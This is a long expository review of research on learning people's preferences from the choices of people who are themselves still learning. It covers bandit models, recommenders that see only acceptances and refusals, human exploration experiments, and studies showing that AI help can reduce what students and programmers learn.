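| Copying the last choice (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | The best option | That their regret grows more slowly than time |
| Averaging (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | The gaps between all rewards | That they are Boltzmann-rational, the value of β, and that their estimates become accurate |
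| Timing the last try (Guo and colleagues) | The gaps between all rewards | The learning rule, and the size of its bonus or margin |
| Policy changes (Ramponi and colleagues) | The weights on known features | That they improve by small steps towards more reward, with many runs from each stage |
| Bundled runs (Sivakumar and colleagues) | The reward in each situation | The same rule for improving, and the size of the steps |
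| Inverting choice probabilities (Petriconi and colleagues) | The gaps the learner currently believes in | Roughly how they randomise, their choice probabilities, their starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards |

What an observer should try to infer depends on what they want to do. Knowing only the best option is enough for someone who will keep ordering from the same menu, but if the kitchen runs out of that dish, the observer won't know what to order instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly say that identifying the best action might not be very useful in practice, and that one may want rewards that still lead to good behaviour in a different environment.

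An observer who wants to predict what someone will order next week should infer that person's beliefs about the options. Those beliefs are a poor guide to what would satisfy the person, unless the observer has another source of information. For example, an observer who also had ratings from people with similar tastes could notice that a diner has given up on a dish after one bad plate.

In all the experiments described here, the learner was a program whose rule the researchers had chosen. A person's β and bonus are unknown. Estimating either from the same choices used to infer the rewards leads to the same ambiguity as with the 78% diner, who could be a careful chooser with a mild preference or a careless one with a strong preference.

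## What changes when the assistant can only recommend?

A film service can put a title at the top of the screen, but it can't make anyone watch it. A recommender therefore has less power than an assistant that makes the choice for the person, but more than an observer. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) asked how quickly a recommender can find a person's favourite while the person is also still looking for it.

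### Accept or refuse

The model has K items, and neither side knows their average rewards at the start. Each round has three steps:

1. The assistant recommends one item.
2. The person accepts or refuses it. Someone who accepts learns how good it was this time, and someone who refuses learns nothing.
3. The assistant sees the answer but never the reward.

An item can be a whole category, such as thrillers or Thai food, so recommending it again doesn't mean showing someone the same film twice.

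The person keeps a confidence interval for each item, much like the bonus in UCB. It stretches from w below the item's average so far to w above it, where

w = √(2α · log n / nᵢ).

Here n is the total number of recommendations the person has accepted, nᵢ is the number they have accepted for item i, and α measures their willingness to explore. (The full model also lets the person's trust in the assistant scale n up or down.) The person refuses an item only if its whole interval lies below another item's, so they accept anything that could still be the best.

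This makes acceptances uninformative. Suppose α is 1, and an assistant alternates between a dish that satisfies the diner 80% of the time and one that does so 55% of the time. After 100 dinners, w is about 0.43 for both dishes. If the diner's averages match the true rates, the intervals overlap until about the 1,940th dinner, and the diner accepts both dishes every time until then.

A refusal is much stronger evidence. It means some other item is clearly ahead in the person's experience. If both items' intervals contain their true averages, a single refusal rules out the refused item as the best.

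The intervals are often wrong early on. The chance that an item's true average lies beyond a given end of its interval is at most about n^(−α). With α = 1, that is up to one in ten after ten accepted recommendations and one in a thousand after a thousand. An early refusal may reflect a single bad plate, and an assistant that took it at face value would permanently drop a good dish.

### Gathering experience before believing refusals

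Yao and colleagues propose an algorithm called BAIR, which has two phases. In the first, the assistant recommends each item until the person refuses it, then moves on to the next. Once the person has refused every item, the assistant starts again with the full list. It doesn't eliminate refused items in this phase. It moves on after a refusal because the person gains experience only by accepting.

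The second phase begins once the person has accepted enough recommendations. The assistant now recommends the remaining item with the fewest acceptances and drops an item the first time the person refuses it. The last item left is its answer.

The length of the first phase follows from the error rate of the intervals. To reach an answer, the second phase relies on K − 1 refusals. Each can mislead in two ways, because the person may underrate the refused item or overrate the one that beat it. If the person has already accepted N recommendations, each of these mistakes has a probability of at most N^(−α). The total chance of a wrong answer is then at most 2(K − 1)/N^α, and keeping it below δ requires

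N = (2(K − 1)/δ)^(1/α).

With four dishes and α = 1, cutting the chance of error δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of accepted dinners needed from 120 to 1,200. If the assistant could see the rewards, the number of tries needed would grow only with log(1/δ), which rises from 3.0 to 5.3, a factor of about 1.8.

The main theorem adds up the costs. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the assistant finds the best item within a number of recommendations on the order of

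(K/δ)^(1/α) + K · √((K/δ)^(1/α) · log(K/δ)) + (αK/Δ²) · log(K/(δΔ)),

where Δ is the gap between the best item and the runner-up. The first term counts acceptances in the first phase, and the second counts refusals. There can't be too many refusals, because the person refuses every item in turn only if their highest average falls each time round, and it can fall only so far. The third term covers the second phase, and it grows with log(1/δ), as it would if the assistant saw the rewards. So nearly all the extra cost of working from yes-or-no answers goes into giving the person enough experience.

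The first phase is shorter when the person is more willing to explore, which corresponds to a higher α. In the four-dish example, it would take 14,400 dinners at α = 0.5, because the person's intervals are narrow and often wrong, but 120 at α = 1 and 11 at α = 2. Making the error limit ten times stricter multiplies the first phase by 10 at α = 1 and by about 3.2 at α = 2. But a higher α lengthens the second phase, because the person keeps accepting poor items for longer.

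### One unlucky first try

Yao and colleagues prove that even a cleverer assistant can't avoid the 1/δ loss, using two situations that produce the same record of acceptances and refusals. In one, item A is slightly better than item B, but the person's first try of A goes very badly. In the other, A really is much worse than B. In both, the person accepts A once, then refuses it and keeps accepting B. The assistant can't tell the situations apart, and it can't make the person try A again. The assistant in the 2019 model could have avoided this problem by ordering A anyway.

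The refusals eventually stop, because w grows slowly with n for an item the person isn't trying. Suppose α = 1, the rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, and B's average doesn't change. If the only try of A scored 3 points below B's average, the person refuses A until they have accepted about 20 recommendations. At 3.5 points below, it takes a little over 200, and at 4 points, more than 2,000. The chance of a first try bad enough to make the person refuse A until they have accepted n recommendations falls roughly as n^(−α), so an assistant has to wait for about δ^(−1/α) acceptances before that chance drops below δ.

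This lower bound matches the first term of the theorem in its dependence on δ but not on K. It also describes a worst case that Yao and colleagues constructed to prove it.

### How the algorithm did in simulation

The experiments used 1,000 random problems for each setting, with α = 1 and the best item beating the runner-up by 0.5. The main comparison was with track-and-stop, a leading method for finding the best option when rewards are visible. Here it had to treat the person's answers as rewards.

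| Items | Allowed error | BAIR: recommendations | BAIR: success | Track-and-stop: recommendations | Track-and-stop: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 413 | 100% | 557 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 512 | 100% | 570 | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 2,421 | 100% | 3,161 | 96.5% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 7,827 | 100% | 5,983 | 97.9% |
| 100 | 5% | 10,826 | 100% | 16,577 | 94.5% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 40,246 | 100% | 37,931 | 97.0% |

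Yao and colleagues read these results as confirming that the total time grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ, but the results show this only once the first phase takes most of the time. With 100 items, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.5% nearly doubled the total, from 20,344 to 40,246. Tightening it tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, multiplied the total by only 1.2 to 3.7, because at 5% the second phase still took most of the time. With two items, the first phase needs only 40 acceptances at 5% and 400 at 0.5%.

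BAIR also succeeded more often than its target required, which suggests that its first phase is too long for ordinary problems. In a test with 100 items, a 99% success target and a less adventurous person (α = 0.8), BAIR made 238,579 recommendations when the full formula set the length of the first phase. With a much shorter first phase, it needed 8,900 and still found the best item 99.9% of the time. Cutting the phase to 100 acceptances lowered the success rate to 98.0%, below the target.

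The simulated people followed the interval rule exactly, which real people won't. When Yao and colleagues made one in ten of the simulated people's decisions random, they changed the second phase to drop an item only after several refusals. With 100 items and a 5% limit, this version found the best item 96.5% of the time, against 93.0% for track-and-stop.

### Two items at a time

In the same group's follow-up, *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the assistant instead offers two items and sees which one the person picks. Each item is a list of d features, such as how spicy or how expensive a dish is, and the person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of them. The person doesn't know their own weights and estimates them from what they have tried, so they judge an item well only if they have tried similar ones.

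The assistant keeps a region of weights that the person might have. Each choice between two items rules out part of that region, since someone who picks the spicier of two otherwise similar dishes probably gives spice a positive weight. If the person already knew their weights, the assistant could rely on every choice. With a learner, it first checks whether the person has enough experience for their choice to be informative. If not, it leaves the region unchanged and offers a pair that adds experience where the person has least.

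Both items in that pair combine the most familiar direction with the least familiar one, but they go opposite ways along the least familiar one, like two versions of a regular curry, one much hotter than usual and one much milder. Whichever the person picks, they learn something about spice. This avoids the problem of the unlucky first try, but only because the person has to pick one of the two, whereas a real diner could turn down both.

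Yao and colleagues prove that the assistant's regret over T rounds is at most on the order of d² · T^(1/2 + γ), ignoring logarithms. γ ranges from 0 to 1/2 and is higher for people who learn more slowly or choose more erratically. When γ is near 0, this growth with T is close to the best any assistant could achieve. As γ approaches 1/2, the bound grows almost in proportion to T, so it no longer guarantees that the assistant learns much.

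In simulations, three existing methods for learning from comparisons did worse because they assume that a person's answers don't depend on what the person has tried. One of them held up when the person started with broad experience but got worse when that experience was lopsided. The practical advice is to show people varied items early, so that their later choices are more informative about what they want.

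### Recommendations and the filter bubble

In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) show how people can get trapped in a narrow range of content, known as a filter bubble, even without the recommenders that are often blamed for it. They wanted to explain an earlier study in which film viewers' choices narrowed over time even when the viewers weren't following recommendations.

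In their model, 200 items sit around a circle, with similar items next to each other. A person picks 20 of them, one at a time. Each pick reveals that item's value and shifts the person's estimates for its neighbours. A small version has four items, all with an estimated value of 0. The person tries item 0 and finds it worth 0.5. The person's estimate rises to 0.25 for the two neighbours and to 0.125 for the item on the far side, so they try a neighbour next.

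If item 0 turns out to be worth −0.5, the estimates fall by the same amounts, and the far item now looks best. A risk-averse person may still choose a nearby item, because they are less uncertain about its value. In this example, that happens when their risk aversion exceeds 4/3 on the model's scale.

So good experiences keep people nearby, and for cautious people bad ones can too. In effect, they are greedy learners with a longer menu.

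In this model, the assistant recommends items by telling people how much of each item's value is common to everyone. With these recommendations, people explored more widely and, on average, enjoyed their choices more. Their choices also became more alike, because they all heard about the same items. The benefit depends on the generous assumption that the recommender knows the shared part of the value exactly and reports it honestly.

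Variety by itself was a poor measure of how well people did. Without recommendations, people who didn't mind risk were less satisfied when their choices were more varied, because disappointment led them to move across the circle.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) later tested some of these ideas in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, using a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. For each of over 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site would most recommend and split them at random into three groups. For six months, the site recommended only films from the first group. Surveys asked about films from the first two groups, so users had at least thought about films in the second. The third group was a control.

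Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Being asked about a film added 0.2 percentage points, and a recommendation added 1.8. Recommendations also moved their expectations towards the site's prediction when users were very uncertain about a film. Watching a film changed what users expected of similar films, as the 2019 model assumes, but there was no sign that recommending a film did.

These results expose a gap in the accept-or-refuse model, where the person learns only from items they accept and not from the recommendation itself. If people do learn from recommendations, an acceptance may partly reflect the assistant's own prediction, and counting it as independent confirmation would make the assistant overconfident. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) models Netflix viewing so that a recommendation can both make people aware of a title and tell them something about how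 much they would like it.

The 2019 paper also argues that recommenders should ask people what they expect to like. Someone who has just enjoyed *John Wick* will probably watch the sequel anyway, so recommending it may be accurate but adds little. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that MovieLens users predicted their own ratings of films they hadn't seen better than the recommender did. Most recommenders don't ask for such predictions, only about general tastes or past experiences. A predicted rating would also show the assistant how far a refused item falls short, which it can't learn from the refusal alone.

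All of these recommenders try to find what the person likes best, but a seller may prefer that the person doesn't find out. In the model by Della Lena and colleagues, a provider chooses which goods a consumer tries together and can halt her learning by choosing combinations that never surprise her. Suppose she thinks a wine is worth 6 and a cheese 4, when the wine is really worth 4 and the cheese 6. If the shop sells her only the pair, she gets the 10 she expected every time and never corrects either estimate.

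## How do real people explore, and what do an assistant's suggestions do to them?

An assistant trained on simulated learners can help a real person only if the person behaves enough like one of them. Psychologists and economists have tested people on bandit problems since at least the 1970s, usually for small sums of money. Their results give a rough idea of which simulated learners are realistic.

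### Too much exploration, too little, or both

The early experiments seem to contradict each other. Pandya and colleagues list studies from 1973 and 1995 in which people explored too little, a 2001 dissertation by Anderson in which they explored too much, and a 1997 experiment that found both.

In *An experimental analysis of the bandit problem* (1997), Banks, Olson and Porter gave people two kinds of bandit. In one, the best strategy always takes the option that looks better now, so people can go wrong only by exploring too much, while in the other the best strategy never takes that option, so they can go wrong only by exploring too little. People treated the two differently, in the direction the theory predicts. However, many people's threshold for switching drifted during the experiment, though the theory says it should stay constant.

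Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, criticize several early designs. Anderson's instructions implied a different distribution of payoffs from the one the experiment used, and the 1973 study didn't tell people how the options got their payoffs. The right amount of exploration depends on what someone has reason to expect, so it is hard to judge whether people explored the right amount when their instructions were vague or wrong.

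In their own experiment, 215 American college students drew tickets from two or three boxes in 30 games of about 25 draws each. Every box had a fixed share of winning tickets, and the students knew that any share from none to all was equally likely. With two boxes, they chose the one with the lower estimated rate 18% to 19% of the time, while the best strategy would do so 3% of the time. With three, they passed over the box with the highest estimated rate 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 6% for the best strategy.

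But the students didn't direct this extra exploration well. When two boxes have the same estimated rate, the best strategy draws from the one with fewer draws so far, because the result is more informative. The students chose that less-used box less than 20% of the time when it wasn't the one they had just drawn from. They also found the truly better box less often than the best strategy does.

### A faint version of win-stay-lose-shift

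Hudja and Woods then fitted 14 published strategies to each student's choices. A loose form of win-stay-lose-shift, in which people tend to switch after a loss but don't always, fit best for 109 of the 215 students. Reinforcement learning, in which an option becomes more likely the more it has paid, fit best for another 66. Thompson sampling fit best for three students and epsilon-greedy for only one, although Chan and colleagues' simulations had made an epsilon-greedy learner look like a decent default assumption.

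An assistant could infer every outcome from the choices of someone who followed win-stay-lose-shift exactly. The students' choices were much less informative. In the two-box game without a fixed end, they switched after 21% of losing draws and 6% of winning ones. If wins and losses are equally likely, the probability that a switch followed a loss is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.06), or 78%. The probability that a repeat followed a win is only 0.94/(0.94 + 0.79), or 54%, and about 86% of choices are repeats. An assistant that followed one person's whole history could do better than these averages, but its evidence would usually be very weak.

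The students also switched less as each game went on, whatever the last draw had paid, which strict win-stay-lose-shift doesn't allow. Hudja and Woods therefore tried models with a bias towards the last choice. In one of them, the value V of the option just used becomes (1 − α)V + αr, where r is the reward and α sets how fast old results fade. The person then stays with option i with probability

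exp(λVᵢ) / [exp(λVᵢ) + Σ exp(λ(Vⱼ + c))],

where the sum covers the other options, λ works like β in the Boltzmann model, and c is a penalty for switching, at or below zero. This model and a similar one gave the best fit for 168 of the 215 students, and they also did best with a new sample.

The bias matters to anyone inferring preferences from choices. Suppose λ is 5, c is −0.3 and a diner thinks two dishes are equally good. The diner orders the same dish again 82% of the time. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 5 would infer that the diner gets 0.3 more satisfaction from that dish, though the diner is only repeating the last order.

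### Exploring on purpose and by accident

A person's odd choices may be deliberate, like those of a UCB learner, or random, like those of an epsilon-greedy one. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) separates the two by comparing games with one free choice to games with six. When people have only one choice, they can't use what they learn from it. With six choices, people leaned more towards the less-known option, which is directed exploration, and their choices also became noisier, which is random exploration.

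Before letting people choose freely, the experimenters had them try each option a set number of times, so they might see three results from one option and only one from the other. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 100 points. In the longer games, people picked the less-tried option half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. These required trials probably explain much of the contrast with Hudja and Woods, whose students chose freely from the beginning. The less-known box was therefore often one the students had already abandoned, and their bias towards repeating their last choice made them less likely to return to it.

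People who seek information also don't always do it well. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* compares three exploration tasks. In the task Wilson and colleagues used, directed exploration had no effect on what people earned. In another, where the payoffs drift over time, people avoided uncertain options even though they would have earned much more by seeking them out.

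*Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (Gershman, 2017) connects the two kinds of exploration to different algorithms. UCB is directed, because it adds a bonus for uncertainty that shifts the point at which a person switches from one option to another. Suppose the bonus equals the uncertainty, which is 0.1 for a diner's favourite dish and 0.3 for a new one. The diner then orders the new dish unless its estimated average is more than 0.2 lower. Thompson sampling makes choices more random when all the options are more uncertain. If one dish looks better by 0.1 and beliefs follow bell curves, a Thompson sampler orders it 76% of the time when the uncertainty about each dish is 0.1, but 59% of the time when it is 0.3.

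Gershman found evidence of both patterns in two experiments, and a hybrid algorithm fitted best. That hybrid most resembles a cross between the UCL and Thompson learners that Chan and colleagues simulated, which were the two whose early choices revealed least.

*Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* uses a model that performed best in an earlier comparison. The model combines Thompson sampling, a bonus for new options and, as in epsilon-greedy, a small share of purely random choices. Epsilon-greedy may therefore describe part of how people explore, even if it is a poor description of the whole.

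*Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* reports a habit that none of the simulated learners shows. In one of its tasks, people only gathered information before making a final choice. Overall, they tended to sample the option they were less sure about, but at the start they also sampled one option several times in a row, until they had learned a certain amount about it. An assistant that counts choices would mistake that repeated option for a favourite.

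### Takeaways and groceries

Laboratory bandit tasks reward people with points or money. Choosing food is closer to how people find out what they like, and two large studies of food purchases reached rather different conclusions.

Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, analysed online food delivery orders and found that people actively try to reduce their uncertainty about restaurants. A good meal also made customers more likely to order from other restaurants of the same type, and a bad one reduced that likelihood by even more. These customers resemble UCB learners who also judge options by their features, like the simulated people in Yao and colleagues' second paper.

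Supermarket shoppers behaved more like greedy learners. In a 2017 study covered by Neuroscience News, Peter Riefer and colleagues followed more than 280,000 shoppers' choices of six products over several years. The longer shoppers had bought the same product, the less likely they were to try another. Someone who worried that the alternatives might have improved in the meantime would become more likely to try one. Each person also tried new things at a stable rate, and one of the researchers suggested that people have individual "exploration personalities".

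*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* proposes that people's preferences move towards whatever they have chosen, which would explain this kind of pattern. If so, repeated purchases partly create the liking they seem to reveal. Sorting may also contribute, because the shoppers who like a product most have the least reason to leave and so tend to have the longest runs.

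Riefer and colleagues also found that shoppers preferred coupons for alternatives when they had only recently settled on a product. This suggests that people are most likely to accept an assistant's new suggestion early in a run of repeat choices.

### Suggestions to people playing slot machines

Pandya and colleagues tested the effect of suggestions directly by recruiting 52 people online to play six slot machines with fixed odds. Each pull gave between 0 and 4 points, and a game lasted 30 pulls. Everyone played alone and with each of four algorithms, in varying order. On every pull, the person first named a machine, then saw which one the algorithm would choose, and could then pick any of them. The algorithms used the rewards but couldn't act, the opposite of the assistant in the 2019 paper.

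The four algorithms covered a range from too little exploration to too much:

- Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 (0.1-greedy).
- Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.9 (0.9-greedy).
- UCB.
- Horizon-aware UCB (HA-UCB), which multiplies the uncertainty bonus by a number that falls steadily from 1 on the first pull to 0 on the last.

The last change matters in a short game. On pull 25, UCB gives a bonus of about 1.5 points to a machine that has been tried three times, so it may still recommend an experiment when there is little time left to use the result. HA-UCB gives it about 0.25.

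People playing alone had an average regret of 23 points. The table compares the algorithms alone with human-algorithm teams, and shows how strongly people agreed afterwards that they had trusted the algorithm and followed its advice.

| Algorithm | Regret alone | Team's regret | Trusted it | Followed its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-UCB | 22 | Lowest | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| UCB | 23 | 6 above the HA-UCB team | 4.2 | 4.0 |
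| 0.1-greedy | 36 | 4 above the HA-UCB team | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.9-greedy | 40 | More than 4 above the HA-UCB team | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Only HA-UCB improved on what people did alone, and people working with it also beat HA-UCB playing by itself. Pandya and colleagues suggest that people contributed a better sense of what a good machine looks like, since HA-UCB starts with no information, and that HA-UCB's suggestions led people to try machines they would otherwise have skipped.

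How well an algorithm did alone was a poor predictor of how much it helped people. Working alone, HA-UCB beat UCB by one point, but as a teammate it beat UCB by six. When each worked alone, UCB beat 0.1-greedy by 13 points, yet people did about equally well with either. Pandya and colleagues call the six-point gap significant. They report no test of whether the best team beat both of its members, so that result is less certain than it looks from the averages.

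### Influence that arrives late

People switched to the algorithm's suggestion about 4% of the time, or roughly once in a 30-pull game. This rate was similar for all four algorithms, so the differences above probably don't come from people taking the better advice more often.

The suggestions seem to have changed people's later choices rather than their current ones, an effect Pandya and colleagues call implicit influence. They measured how many pulls passed before a person chose a machine the algorithm had suggested. For comparison, they ran each algorithm on the games people had played alone and counted the pulls before people chose what it would have suggested. With HA-UCB, the delay fell from 5.4 pulls without suggestions to fewer than two with them. With 0.1-greedy, it stayed at about 2.5, because people were already doing roughly what it would have advised.

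The procedure may have lowered the 4% figure. People had to name a machine before seeing any advice, and they may have been reluctant to change a choice they had just made. People might agree immediately more often if a recommender showed its suggestion first.

If the effect holds up, an assistant that learns from choices faces two problems. If it counts only immediate acceptances, it will conclude that its suggestions barely matter. And the person's next unprompted choice, like an accepted recommendation, will not be fully independent evidence of their taste.

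### Two ways of exploring

Pandya and colleagues also sorted the 52 participants by hand into two groups, based on how widely they spread their pulls when playing alone. One group of 21 tried nearly every machine early on and then stuck to one or two. The other 31 kept exploring at about the same rate to the end.

Of the settlers, 57% got their best score with HA-UCB, which also explores first and then settles. The settlers' average regret was 16 with its help, compared with 22 for HA-UCB alone. Only 16% of the samplers did best with HA-UCB, while 39% did best with 0.1-greedy, although it is a much weaker algorithm. The settlers did worse with 0.1-greedy than with no help, and they trusted it less than the samplers did. Pandya and colleagues conclude that people do better with an algorithm that explores as they do.

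The samplers match 0.1-greedy only loosely. The algorithm takes the best-looking machine 90% of the time, so it mostly exploits, while the samplers spread their pulls more evenly than someone who used five machines equally and ignored the sixth. They are alike mainly in that their exploration hardly changes after the start of a game. The gains from matching are also smaller than the percentages make them look. Samplers who did better with 0.1-greedy than with HA-UCB gained 13 points on average, while those who did better with HA-UCB gained 19, so the samplers as a whole did about equally well with the two algorithms.

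The groups came from inspecting the same small sample that produced the result, and a 30-pull game involves a lot of luck. The finding is a good reason to run a larger study, but it is too weak to justify giving people different assistants.

Slot machines also differ from tastes in that their odds never change, everyone agrees that more points are better, and the experimenter can calculate regret. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found in a test with human users that preferences change over time, although bandit models usually assume they stay fixed. An algorithm such as HA-UCB, which explores early and settles late, might give poor advice to someone whose tastes are changing.

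### Narrowing the options

A stronger form of help limits what people can choose. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), people played a game about containing wildfires, choosing at each step from a set of actions that an AI system had narrowed. With the right amount of narrowing, they scored higher than both the average person playing alone and the AI system playing alone, and the differences were statistically significant.

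The right amount of freedom isn't known in advance, so the researchers treated choosing it as a separate bandit problem, with each degree of narrowing as an arm. Their algorithm found a good setting with less error than a competing method.

This experiment was much larger than the slot machine study and directly tested whether a person and an AI system can do better together than either does alone, so it is stronger evidence that they can. It is less informative about preferences, because a wildfire game has a score, so the AI system can learn which actions are bad before anyone plays. With tastes, an assistant would have to remove options before knowing whether the person would like them, and the person can't learn about an option that never appears. The epsilon-greedy diner had the same problem with a counting assistant.

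Pandya and colleagues didn't examine how people explore after the suggestions stop. *Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) proposes an experiment to examine this. Some people would get an AI system's advice at the start, and others would get the same advice only after exploring alone.

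## How can help slow or stop a person's own learning?

The slot machine and wildfire experiments measured how well people did while they had help. Someone who is still learning also needs to know more afterwards, and help can improve their immediate result while reducing what they learn from it. An assistant can act first, so the person never has the experience. It can show them only what fits their current beliefs. It can also be right so often that they stop judging for themselves.

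### When the assistant takes over the part that teaches

An assistant that acts before a person does prevents learning only if the person learns from the part it takes over. A diner learns by tasting the food, so even when a counting assistant overrides every request for the new dish, the diner keeps learning about the dishes that arrive. A student who is given a finished solution to an equation misses almost all of the learning, which comes from working it out.

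The best field evidence therefore comes from studies of learning skills. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which nearly a thousand high school students got different kinds of help with mathematics practice. The trial ran in Turkey in autumn 2023, in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used an AI tutor that had teacher input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school. The rest had only textbooks and notes.

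During practice, students with the plain chatbot earned grades 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor earned grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the tools away, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues found that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that its users did no better on the later test than students who had practised alone, despite their much higher practice grades.

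*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a smaller trial in which 52 programmers each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with AI were not significantly faster than those without it, and they scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, while those with AI ran into one. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how the library works, so Shen and Tamkin think that solving them taught the control group what the quiz tested. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly,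 because it varied access to AI and not the number of errors.

Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The four programmers who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz and finished in 19.5 minutes on average, against 23 for the control group. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65% and 22 minutes. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

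The participants also had little reason to learn the library, because they earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible. An hour is a short time for measuring how well someone learns a skill. Shen and Tamkin expect more autonomous coding tools to harm learning more, since the person does even less of the work, but didn't test any.

The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The pattern didn't appear among users linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. AI use may not have caused the slower improvement, since slower learners may have turned to AI more often.

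*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn but are small, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only what they produce with help. Experiments repeatedly find that help improves immediate results but leaves unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending on how the help works. The paper doesn't take this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

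### Showing only what the person already understands

An assistant can also hold back a person's learning without doing any of their work. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of infection. An algorithm chooses which tests the doctor orders, and the doctor interprets the results. The algorithm has the correct weight for each test, while the doctor has to learn the weights by using the tests.

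The true risk is a weighted sum of the test results. Call the true weight of test i aᵢ and the weight the doctor gives it hᵢ. If all the results are on the same scale and independent of each other, the doctor's average squared error is

Σ aᵢ² over the tests not ordered + Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests ordered,

plus a constant that the choice of tests doesn't affect. Leaving out a test costs whatever it would have revealed, and ordering it costs whatever the doctor gets wrong in reading it. A test therefore helps only if the doctor's weight lies between zero and twice the true weight.

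In the paper's example, there are three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if left out | Error if ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the algorithm does best by ordering tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so much that ordering all three gives an error of 0.2525, worse than the 0.14 from ordering none. Noti and colleagues call this the trade-off between informativeness and divergence, where divergence is the gap between the doctor's reading and the correct one. Weather apps make a similar choice when they display humidity, which most people can interpret, even though the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel.

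A second trade-off appears when the doctor sees many patients. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm orders all three tests every time, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. If it orders only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns to read test 1. Ordering only tests 2 and 3 gives a lower total error over two patients (0.1825 versus 0.2525), but over three patients its total reaches 0.2725 and ordering all three tests is better.

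Patience and the speed of learning determine the choice. Patience, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much each patient counts compared with the one before. It can also stand for the chance that the doctor and the algorithm will work together on another patient, and they can then expect to see 1/(1 − δ) patients in total. In the paper's main example of a learning rule, a share w of the doctor's misjudgement remains after each use of a test, so w = 0 means learning in one step.

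Suppose one option is more informative than another by I and the doctor misreads it more by D, both measured in squared error. If D is larger than I, the algorithm should choose the more informative option only when δ is at least

(D − I) / (D − w² · I).

For test 1 compared with leaving it out, I is 0.09 and D is 0.25, which gives these thresholds:

| Share of misjudgement left after each use (w) | Patience needed to order test 1 | Expected number of patients |
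|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Even when the doctor learns slowly, the early mistakes are worth making if the doctor and the algorithm will see a few dozen patients together. The threshold can be low even when the person is wrong about the direction of a feature's effect. In another of the paper's examples, the algorithm can show only one of two features at a time, and the person thinks the more informative one lowers the outcome when it raises it. For someone who learns in one step, the threshold is about 0.6.

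Noti and colleagues prove that these patterns hold generally. A more patient algorithm selects more informative sets, and with enough patience it always selects the most informative set allowed. A faster learner gets a set at least as informative as a slower learner does. As a result, a moderately patient algorithm may never show the most useful test to the people who need the most practice with it.

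They also prove that the algorithm can always do as well as possible by choosing one set and never changing it. It therefore never needs to start with the familiar tests and work up to the difficult one. If staying with the familiar tests is worthwhile for one more patient, it is also worthwhile for the patient after that, since the doctor will then read the familiar tests a little better and test 1 exactly as badly. The expected future is no shorter either. So if test 1 isn't worth teaching today, it still won't be after a thousand patients.

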